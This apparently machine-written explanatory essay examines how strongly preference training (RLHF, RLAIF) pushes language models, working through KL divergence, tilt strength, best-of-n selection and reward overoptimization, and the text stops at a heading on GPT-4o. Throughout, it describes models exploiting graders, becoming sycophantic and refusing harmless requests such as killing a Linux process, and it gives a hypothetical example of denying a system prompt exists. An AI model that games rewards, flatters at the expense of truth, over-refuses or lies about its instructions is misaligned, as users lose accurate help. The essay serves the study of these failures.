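# How strong the optimization pressure of current preference training really is

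## What preference training does and how its pressure is measured

Preference training is the stage of building a chat assistant in which a developer adjusts a language model using judgements of which answers are better. People make these judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), while an AI makes them in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), often by applying a constitution, a natural-language document of principles for the assistant. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* explains that the method suits goals that people can judge easily but can hardly write down as an exact reward. Helpfulness is one such goal, since almost anyone can pick the more helpful of two replies.

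One view is that preference training is mild, so the model still interprets instructions and principles roughly as a person would. The other is that reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever scores well, including loopholes, especially in the long training runs on reasoning and agentic tasks that developers have added since late 2024.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argue for something close to the mild view in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, a language model first learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training, called post-training, mainly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They add that much heavier post-training could weaken the account. Zhou and colleagues (2023) went further with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that post-training only picks a format and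 a tone. By contrast, Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls reinforcement learning "a very strong optimizer" that extracts all the available reward from its environment. *Lecture 9*, from the course that accompanies the book, rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis because post-training has advanced a lot.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a strong optimizer changes a model little if it runs briefly or under a heavy penalty. Settling the dispute therefore depends partly on measuring how hard developers actually run the optimizer.

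### The training pipeline

Pretraining comes first and produces a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. The base model can already serve as a crude assistant when given the opening of a dialogue to continue, so some of the assistant's character exists before any training with rewards. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question.

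The developer then fine-tunes the base model on examples of good replies to prompts, still training it to predict text. This fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference model, which is the starting point for reinforcement learning and the baseline with which researchers compare the result, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes.

Next comes the reward model. Judges see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a separate network learns to give each answer a number, its reward, so that the difference between two rewards predicts the choice. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers answer y to answer y′ is

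1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

where r is the reward. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only differences count, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more probable. Because the reward model stands in for the judges, the network is also trained toward the reward model's mistakes. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the underlying objective keeps the same form when the reward comes from a program that checks the result.

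In RLAIF, an AI model compares the answers instead of a person. Willison (2024), a programmer and blogger, quotes Anthropic's description of how it trained Claude's character. Claude writes messages relevant to a trait, such as questions about values. Given the written traits, it then produces several answers to each message and ranks them by how well they fit those traits. Anthropic trains a preference model on the rankings, and people adjust the traits by hand. *Lecture 13*, from the same course as *Lecture 9*, describes this as very similar to constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier method of training on AI judgements guided by written principles.

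When an AI judge ranks answers by a principle, the principle can be misread at two points. The judge has to take it in its ordinary sense, and the model in training may then learn either that sense or only the judge's habits. A model can also learn principles without a grader. *Lecture 13* reports that Anthropic confirmed supervised training on a document describing Claude's character. A model trained this way learns to predict the text, so no reward pushes it towards a loophole.

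### Distance, penalty and tilt

To express how far training has moved a model, researchers compare two probability distributions over answers to one prompt: q for the reference model and p for the trained model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

KL(p ‖ q) = the average of log [p(y) / q(y)] over answers y that the trained model writes

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the trained model drops answers that held half of the reference model's probability and doubles the chance of each of the rest, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If it always gives one answer that the reference model would give once in a million tries, the divergence is 13.8 nats. Narrowing the range of answers raises the divergence much less than taking up unlikely ones, as Lambert also notes.

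Divergence adds up over the length of an answer. Lambert's sample code sums the log-ratios of all the tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), so a slight shift at each token can total many nats in a long answer. The divergence per answer can therefore be much larger than the divergence per token.

Most RLHF implementations use the divergence as a penalty. They try to maximize

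average reward − (1/t) × KL(p ‖ q)

where t is the tilt strength. A larger t means a weaker penalty. For each prompt, the ideal solution is

p(y) = q(y) × exp(t × r(y)) / Z

Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by the exponential of tilt strength times reward. Dividing these products by Z, their sum over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to one.

Multiplying the objective by −t turns the task into minimizing the average of log [p(y) / (q(y) × exp(t × r(y)))]. This average equals the KL divergence between p and the tilted distribution, minus log Z. Log Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best p is the tilted distribution.

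Suppose the reference model gives answer A nine times in ten and answer B once in ten, and the grader scores B one point higher. The formula then yields:

| Tilt strength | Probability of B | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 69% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 94% | 1.96 |
| no limit | 100% | 2.30 |

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the two ends of this scale. Zero tilt returns the reference model, and unlimited tilt maximizes reward over the answers that the reference model can produce. Being limited to those answers is a weak restriction because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of text. At high tilt, even a bizarre answer can become the most likely one if its reward is high enough.

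*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* treats the formula as a generalized Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, and the exponential of the reward takes the place of evidence. This fits the mild view fairly well, since training would shift a model's estimate of which character it is playing. But a reward is evidence only of what the grader favours. Marks and colleagues themselves think the data don't fully support the strict version of this idea, in which fine-tuning only conditions a predictive model.

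The formula is also an idealization. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that PPO approximates it when a run nearly converges and the network is flexible enough. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas training a real network on one prompt changes its answers to others. The persona account is largely a theory of that spillover.

Some authors use β for t and others use it for 1/t. Lambert multiplies the penalty by β, as does *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), so a large β keeps the model close to the reference. Shapira and colleagues multiply the reward by β, so a large β moves the model far from the reference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses β for the tilt in its experiments and for the noise in judges' choices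 in its theory. A β of 0.1 can therefore mean a tilt strength of 10 or of 0.1. Shapira and colleagues call the multiplier of the reward the "tilt strength", which avoids the confusion. A tilt strength can only be interpreted alongside the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the tilt.

### Best-of-n selection

A developer can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-n selection, the reference model writes n answers and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest, so a larger n means more optimization pressure.

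The KL divergence of this procedure is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.84 nats for n = 16. For years researchers took this expression to be the exact value, before Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The procedure can do no more than always return the better answer, so the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close to the true value when each individual answer is very improbable, as with most long texts, and n is not too large.

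Aouad and colleagues used up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, for which the bound is only about 8 nats. Yet a small divergence can make a large difference in the grader's judgments. Beirami and colleagues show that the selected answer can beat a fresh answer from the reference model in up to n/(n + 1) of comparisons. For n = 16, that is 94%, with a divergence of less than 2 nats.

### Four meanings of "strong pressure"

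People who call preference training strong or weak may mean how far the model has moved, how many training episodes it went through, how much compute was used, or how easily the model can exploit the grader. These measures conflict often enough to cause real disagreement.

KL divergence measures how far the model has moved. Tilt strength is a setting that affects this distance, but the two do not increase in proportion. In the example with answers A and B, going from a tilt of 5 to an unlimited tilt adds only a third of a nat, because the model has almost no further to move. The distance also depends on the method, and Lambert reports that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection does.

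An episode is one attempt at a task together with its score. More episodes usually move a model further from its starting point, but a heavier penalty slows that movement, so two runs can reach the same distance after very different numbers of steps. Lambert also describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), who found that when many solutions would score well, reinforcement learning on a model's own answers favours those close to the starting model. A long run may therefore end closer to the starting model than its length suggests.

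Compute depends on the size of the network and the length of each answer as well as the number of episodes. A comment in the forum thread *the persona selection model* uses this measure, citing *AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development in which training for agency starts to affect models significantly as its compute overtakes that of pretraining. That is a reasonable worry, but a compute figure doesn't show how the training changed the model.

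How exploitable the grader is does not depend on the optimization effort, but it determines what that effort produces. Lambert mentions models that learned to write long, confident answers, which score well but help no more than short ones, and models that repeated rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model raised the score. In their analysis of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, Shapira and colleagues make the general point that pressure can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create one.

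Aouad and colleagues studied how distance and the quality of the grader interact, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained much smaller reward models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, used the small models to select answers, and checked the selections against the large one. The best gain they could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but growth was very slow under either fit.

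Their theory implies that the distance a set of comparisons can support grows only with the logarithm of its size, so ten times as much data allows about 2.3 more nats before further optimization risks exploiting the grader's errors. The experiments used only selection and reweighting of sampled answers, with no human judges or actual reinforcement learning, so the figure is a rough guide.

The clearest definition of "optimization pressure" is the distance that training moves a model towards answers its grader scores highly. The number of training episodes, the amount of compute and the grader's faults help to explain why moving a given distance did or did not do harm.

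### Human-like reading

The mild view also makes a claim about human-like reading that no measurement in nats can settle. Human-like reading means understanding an instruction or principle as a sensible person would and acting on that understanding, and a model can fail at either part.

Lambert gives a 2023 example of a model failing to understand a request. A user asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), and the chat model refused on the grounds that it should not harm processes or other living beings. Lambert cautions against blaming the training method alone, since the guidelines for the training data and the way developers deployed the model also contributed. When a model does understand a request, failure to act on that understanding is harder to spot, because asking a model what a rule means tests only its understanding. A model may be able to explain exactly what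 a user wanted and still produce the long, confident answer that its reward model scores highly.

Suppose a constitution says that an assistant should not disclose its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, when that prompt asks for confidentiality. A person who followed this rule at work would tell a curious customer that the instructions are private. Someone looking for loopholes would notice that denying the instructions exist also discloses nothing, and may end the conversation more smoothly. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar pair of replies that both keep the secret, though one is untruthful. They predict that training on the untruthful reply would give the assistant a persona more willing to lie.

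The tilt formula gives some idea of when the loophole would become the more common reply. Suppose the reference model declines openly nine times in ten and denies having instructions once in ten. If the grader checks only for disclosure, both replies earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel, and the odds stay at nine to one at any tilt strength. If the judges find the denial slightly more pleasant, and the grader comes to score it one point higher, the denial becomes answer B in the table. It rises to 23% of replies at a tilt strength of 1 and to 69% at a tilt strength of 3, and this can happen even if the model has understood the principle.

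## 2019 to 2024: preference training held close to the base model

The belief that preference training is mild rests largely on experiments from the method's first five years. Researchers kept their models close to the starting point in those years, partly because they had learned that models that moved much further got higher reward but gave worse answers.

### Stories and summaries at 6 to 18 nats

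In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Labellers picked the best of four continuations about 5,000 times for each style, and a reward model learned from their picks. The training program adjusted the KL penalty so that the model settled at a chosen distance from the original model, 10 nats for the cheerful style and 6 for the descriptive one. Each continuation had 24 tokens, so 10 nats is about 0.4 nats per token. Labellers preferred the trained model to the original in 88% of comparisons for the cheerful style and 86% for the descriptive one.

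The penalty also helped define the task. Labellers judged only style, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In a test without the penalty, where an automatic sentiment classifier graded the text, the model continued the same opening twice with nearly identical strings of exclamation marks and cheerful words.

A coding error in the same project illustrates how little the penalty guarantees beyond fluency. The error reversed the sign of the reward, but the penalty still favoured natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

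Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarize, using 60,000 labels. It learned to copy whole sentences, and did so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The instructions told labellers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, which is the easiest way to be accurate and the easiest thing for a hurried labeller to check. By the team's count, 29 of 30 news summaries contained only supported statements, compared with 6 of 30 before training. Labellers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. The team concluded that the labellers had rewarded something other than the quality it wanted. A person asked for a summary would rarely hand in sentences copied from the article, so this is a small failure to read the request as a person would, and it happened despite the penalty for moving away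 from the base model.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to the Reddit task with larger models and supervised the labellers much more closely. Their final model with 1.3 billion parameters ended 18 nats from the reference model, and the one with 6.7 billion ended 14 nats away. Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned from examples. Results like this made the method appear to improve models substantially without moving them far from the reference model.

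Three of their runs had the same reward model and the same starting model but different penalties:

| Penalty coefficient | Tilt strength | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 14 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 19.0 |

Halving the penalty multiplied the distance by five. To see the effect of optimizing further, the team trained a range of models against an earlier reward model and asked labellers to compare the models' summaries with the human-written ones. Labellers preferred the models' summaries more often after light optimization, but less often as optimization increased, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

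Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a model at about 250 nats. Nearly every summary says that somebody "stubbornly" does something despite an attempted compromise, adds a misspelled remark about negative effects, and ends in a plea for help. More than half of the training posts came from a forum about relationships, where this pattern is at least plausible, but the model also applied it to a man who wanted to learn gymnastics. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, so even this model still did part of the task.

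### Reward and the square root of distance

Anthropic extended the method to general chat. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that, for much of a run, reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Their explanation is that a small change to a model raises the reward in proportion to the size of the change, while the KL divergence grows with the square of that size.

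The tilt formula leads to the same law and supplies the constant. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's answers have standard deviation σ. A small tilt t then raises the average reward by about tσ² and moves the model by about t²σ²/2 nats. Eliminating t gives

gain in reward ≈ σ × √(2 × KL)

When σ is one point, a distance of 2 nats gives a gain of 2 points, and a distance of 8 nats gives a gain of 4. Each further point requires more added distance than the last.

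Bai and colleagues inferred that most of their training made only small changes to the original model, a range in which reinforcement learning behaves much like picking the best of several of that model's samples. They conjectured that training in this range only concentrates the model on behaviour it already had, and that new skills might appear where the law's straight line ends. This is probably the closest the early literature came to measuring how mild the training was. But the reward in the law is the grader's score, which can rise just as smoothly when a model exploits the grader's mistakes.

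The penalty did little to keep these models close to the reference model. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence typically remained below 100 nats, so it usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.1 points means a judge prefers the higher-reward answer 52.5% of the time. The authors thought the penalty might be unnecessary. A coefficient of 0.001 corresponds to a tilt strength of 1,000, at which a fully converged model would have kept almost none of the reference model's preferences between answers with different rewards. The models must have stayed close mainly because training stopped long before convergence.

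To see when the assistant began to exploit its reward model, the team split the human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized the assistant against one and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for optimization gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust. The test cannot detect faults that both reward models share, so it may well have missed some exploitation.

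Earlier in the project, many models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed their data collection. Workers had tried to provoke harmful answers and had marked the more harmful of two answers, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid and hardly any of a thoughtful reply to a bad request. A model could get a very good harmlessness score by flatly refusing. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem.

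### Real quality rises and then falls

Human labels are too expensive for tracing the whole curve, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 comparisons with it, used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized a language model against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the optimization was still raising the proxy score. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

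best-of-n selection: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how fast the proxy's faults reduce that improvement. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The best stopping point is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n selection, this is at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone by four times the KL divergence at that point. For reinforcement learning, it is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone by about 7.4 times the KL divergence at that point. Because α/β is in the exponent, a slightly better grader allows a much longer reinforcement-learning run. With invented values, for example, a ratio of 3 puts the best stopping point at 55 nats, and a ratio of 3.5 puts it at 148. In the reinforcement-learning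 experiments, α hardly depended on the size of the proxy, while β shrank as the proxy grew, so no single number of nats is safe for every proxy.

The model in training mattered less than the grader. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, though two sizes are a small sample. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula fitted these methods well too, with GPT-4 judging quality. Smaller models, and models held to a smaller KL divergence, relied more heavily on crude features such as length, so model size does affect the result of training to a given KL divergence.

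Gao and colleagues also found that the penalty let a model reach a higher proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably raise the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping the run earlier. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

They trace the loss of quality to two kinds of error. The first arises when the proxy's score is true quality plus random noise, so selecting high scores partly selects for noise. If quality and noise vary equally, only half of the apparent gain is real, but quality still rises. They think quality falls mostly because of the second kind, which arises when the model's answers are outside the range the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

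Two limits of the experiment affect how much anyone can rely on it now. The gold model stands for perfect human judgement, so the curves leave out labellers' own mistakes, such as their preference for copied sentences in 2019. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader on purpose, and cautioned that the laws might break down once models could.

### An early case of over-optimized principles

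The same problem arose with AI judges working from written principles. *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced Anthropic's method of training on such judgements, which needed no human labels for harm and was partly meant to eliminate the evasive replies that earlier training had encouraged.

When the reinforcement learning went too far, some replies became too harsh towards people who had made harmful requests. The assistant also included stock reassurance in its replies to most hostile prompts, telling the user that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The paper attributes both problems to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Anthropic rewrote some of the principles so that the judge would stop favouring accusatory or overwrought answers. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it tended to be nearly certain, which pushed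 the assistant to extremes, so Anthropic limited the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

The judge may well have interpreted each principle sensibly, since in a single comparison a warm reply to a troubled user is usually better than a cold one. But the training applied that preference repeatedly, until a phrase that would improve one reply appeared in most of them. Still, both faults take the principles too far in ways that anyone who read a few transcripts would notice, so they look more like bad taste than a search for loopholes.

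### Common faults and rare exploits

Most of these failures began as habits of the starting model. GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences before any training with rewards, and slightly overcautious assistants are common. The tilt formula gives very different results for such common faults than for rare exploits.

Suppose that 20% of the reference model's answers contain some fault, and that the grader scores these answers one point higher than the rest. In a separate case, suppose that one answer in a million contains an exploit that also earns one extra point. The formula gives:

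| Tilt strength | Answers with the common fault | KL (nats) | Answers with the rare exploit | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 1 in a million | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 | 2.7 in a million | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 97% | 1.45 | 148 in a million | 0.0006 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 1.61 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 13.8 | almost 100% | 1.61 | 50% | 6.2 |

At a tilt of 1, the fault doubles, while the exploit remains so rare that a developer would probably never see it. The mild view is right that weak pressure hardly affects strange behaviour, but the same pressure is enough to spread an ordinary bad habit.

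The exploit spreads late and quickly, from about one answer in fifty at a tilt of 10 to half of all answers at 13.8, where the model has moved only 6.2 nats. Ziegler and colleagues allowed their descriptive model 6 nats, and the final models of Stiennon and colleagues moved more than twice as far. A small KL distance therefore does not by itself show that training was mild. Six nats is enough for many slight improvements in style, or for a single exploit in half of all answers. Gao and colleagues make the general point that a tiny, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL distance, and that other changes add distance without affecting reward.

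Averaging can also hide how far a model has moved from the base model. Researchers usually report the mean divergence over many prompts, and a mean of 1 nat could come from 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest.

The bonus of one point is arbitrary, and an exploit worth five points would reach half of all answers at a tilt of about 2.8. But the formula assumes that training has converged, and a real run can only reinforce an exploit that it samples. At the starting rate, a run of two million episodes, the length that Ziegler and colleagues used, would sample this exploit about twice.

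### The arguments for mildness and the replies

Korbak, Perez and Buckley made the most formal argument in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). They showed that training with a KL penalty approximates the Bayesian update behind the tilt formula, with the reference model as the prior. On this view, preference training resembles updating the model on one new piece of evidence while keeping the rest of what it has learned.

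*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that the theorem would be reassuring if it held in practice, because a model trained on preferences would then behave like the pretrained model given some extra evidence, and its designers could reason about it that way. But the theorem describes a run that has converged under an explicit penalty, and real runs stay close to the pretrained model mostly by stopping early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that this difference may not matter much, citing experiments by Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues offer the Bayesian picture as a possible reason why their larger language model did not over-optimize more than the smaller one.

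However, the theorem holds at any tilt strength, so it describes the form of the change but not its size. A strong penalty keeps the update modest, while a very weak one lets the reward override the prior wherever rewards differ, as if the reward were nearly certain to be true. At the tilt of 1,000 implied by Bai and colleagues' coefficient, the converged result would still be a Bayesian update, but it would be terrible if the reward model had any serious fault.

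Turner (2022) made a different argument in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to a rewarded action, but the network need not represent the reward or have it as a goal. Turner compares reward to a chisel that shapes the model. So a model that never tries an exploit is never reinforced for it, and a model trained on kind answers may simply become kinder.

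Turner's argument is a good answer to the assumption that a trained model must want reward, but it is much less useful for predicting behaviour. The summarizer at 250 nats presumably had no concept of its reward model, yet it wrote nonsense because each update made nonsense slightly more likely. Turner also called reward-seeking an unlikely result of training, not an impossible one. A model that has read about how developers train models might come to think about its grader, and only experiments can settle how often that happens.

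Belrose and Pope (2023) went furthest, in *AI is easy to control*. They argue that most people turn out decent even though parents and employers can influence them only from outside. Developers can read and change every parameter of a network, and gradient descent, the training procedure, adjusts all of them. They add that models should learn human values early and easily because moral judgements appear throughout the text on which they train.

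I think the first half of this argument would apply equally to training that goes wrong, because gradient descent moves the network towards a higher score whether or not the score is sound. Finer control over the parameters would have helped OpenAI's summarizer exploit its reward model more efficiently. The second half is stronger. If pretraining does supply a good understanding of human values, light training may be enough to bring it out, which fits the good results at 6 to 18 nats. The argument is less reassuring about heavy training, which could change how the model acts even if that understanding remains.

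In August 2024, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote on X that RLHF is "just barely RL", which became the best-known slogan for the view that preference training is mild. He contrasted it with the training of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing to win. Winning is the actual goal of Go, so this training can run for a very long time without the score diverging from the goal. A reward model only approximates people's impressions of an answer. If developers optimize against it for too long, Karpathy wrote, the model produces nonsense that scores highly, such as endless repetition of the word "the". He still thought RLHF was useful, because people find it easier to choose a good answer than to write one.

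He attributes the mildness of preference training to the weakness of the grader, though his remark is often taken as support for the view that such training is harmless. Developers had to stop early because the grader was too easy to fool. By the same reasoning, a grader that is harder to fool, such as a program that checks a proof or runs code, would remove the main reason for stopping.

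## 2022 to 2026: sycophancy appears under weak pressure

Researchers have traced sycophancy to preference training more often than any other fault. People flatter and agree with one another throughout the text that base models learn from, so sycophancy is a common behavior that slight pressure could make more common, like the fault that rose from 20% to 40% of answers at a tilt of 1. Researchers still dispute how much sycophancy preference training adds and whether it counts as exploiting the grader.

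### The first measurements

Perez and colleagues (2022) devised a test that researchers still use. A user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language-technology research. The score is how often the model takes the user's side, so 50% is neutral. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) report in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2023) reran part of the test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

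*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks. The assistants praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least.

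To look for a cause, the team took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, had GPT-4 label the answers on 23 features, and fitted a regression to predict which answer people preferred. Matching the user's views was among the strongest predictors, though people also tended to prefer truthful answers. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

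In the Bradley–Terry model, a 56% preference corresponds to a lead of only 0.24 points of reward. A tilt strength of 10, the gentlest of the three settings that Stiennon and colleagues compared in 2020, would still multiply the odds of the favoured answer by 11. If a fifth of the reference model's answers agreed with the user, 74% of the trained model's answers would, with a KL divergence of about 0.67 nats between the two models. This assumes that the reward model learned the bias exactly and that training converged, but it illustrates how a small, consistent bias can change a model's answers substantially without moving it far from the reference model.

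Sharma and colleagues also tested whether graders prefer agreement to truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote or generated three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive endorsement of the mistake. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. Some of that margin may reflect a preference for more detailed answers, because the bare corrections gave no details. The endorsement usually lost to the explained correction, but it won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

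Crowd workers also tended to choose corrections that came with an explanation, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up, so their errors show that a well-written falsehood can fool raters, but not that raters enjoy flattery. The responses endorsing the misconceptions were also unusually persuasive, because the team had picked each from 4,096 samples.

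Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Picking the best of up to 32 answers, which moves a model by at most 2.5 nats, made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat their misattribution of a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, repeated misattributions and biased feedback became more common. Some sycophancy was present before this stage, and the training did not remove it.

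### How a reward gap becomes a habit

Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimization raises sycophancy and when it lowers it. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let g be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user. Under the tilt formula, the trained model's rate of agreement is the average of g × exp(t × r) over the reference model's answers, divided by Z, which is the average of exp(t × r). Subtracting the reference model's own rate, the average of g, leaves a covariance:

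change in agreement = Cov(g, exp(t × r)) / Z

Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to have a high exponentiated reward among the answers that the reference model already gives. Because g is only ever 0 or 1, the same expression can be written as

change in agreement = a × (1 − a) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where a is the share of the reference model's answers that agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(t × r) over agreeing and correcting answers. At weak pressure, exp(t × r) is close to 1 + t × r and Z is close to 1, which gives

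change in agreement ≈ t × a × (1 − a) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

So any tilt toward higher-reward answers, however small, raises sycophancy if agreeing answers get higher reward on average. A smaller tilt raises it less.

The factor a × (1 − a) explains why a model confident of the facts barely changes. Suppose the gap is one point and the tilt is 0.1. A model that agrees half the time goes from 50% to 52.5%, while one that agrees 1% of the time goes only to 1.1%, because it produces few agreeing answers to reinforce. This protection depends on the pressure being weak. At a tilt of 5, with the same one-point gap on every answer, the second model would go from 1% to 60%.

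Stronger pressure can also lower agreement where weak pressure raises it, because the exponential gives more and more weight to the best-rewarded answers. For example, if every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 corrections score 0 and the remaining excellent one scores 3, agreement has the higher average reward, so a weak tilt raises it. Above a tilt of about 2.25, the rare excellent corrections gain enough weight to push agreement below its starting level. Shapira and colleagues prove an analogous result for best-of-n selection, where a power of each answer's reward rank replaces the exponential.

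Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. The gap depends on the average log-odds of the judges' choices, which can favour one kind of answer even when judges choose the other more often. Suppose nine agreeing answers in ten beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Judges then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average reward slightly favours correction. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt.

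They measured how often the gap occurs using factual questions with a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge attached. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they applied best-of-n selection to a different model, agreement rose with n on those prompts and fell on the rest. A checkpoint trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

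The gap predicted the direction for a second model, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The size of the gap is less certain, because the instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and the reward models had at most 7 billion parameters. Correction scored higher on most prompts, which helps to explain the mixed results of Sharma and colleagues.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

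λ = (1/t) × log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if that is negative. If agreeing answers always earn exactly one point more, the penalty is one point. Among all the policies that meet this condition, the result stays closest in KL divergence to what training would otherwise have produced. It leaves the reference model's existing sycophancy in place. The team did not test this minimal version, though it cites Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-n selection with a cruder agreement penalty. Any such penalty depends on a program that detects agreement, and a model under enough pressure could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

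### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

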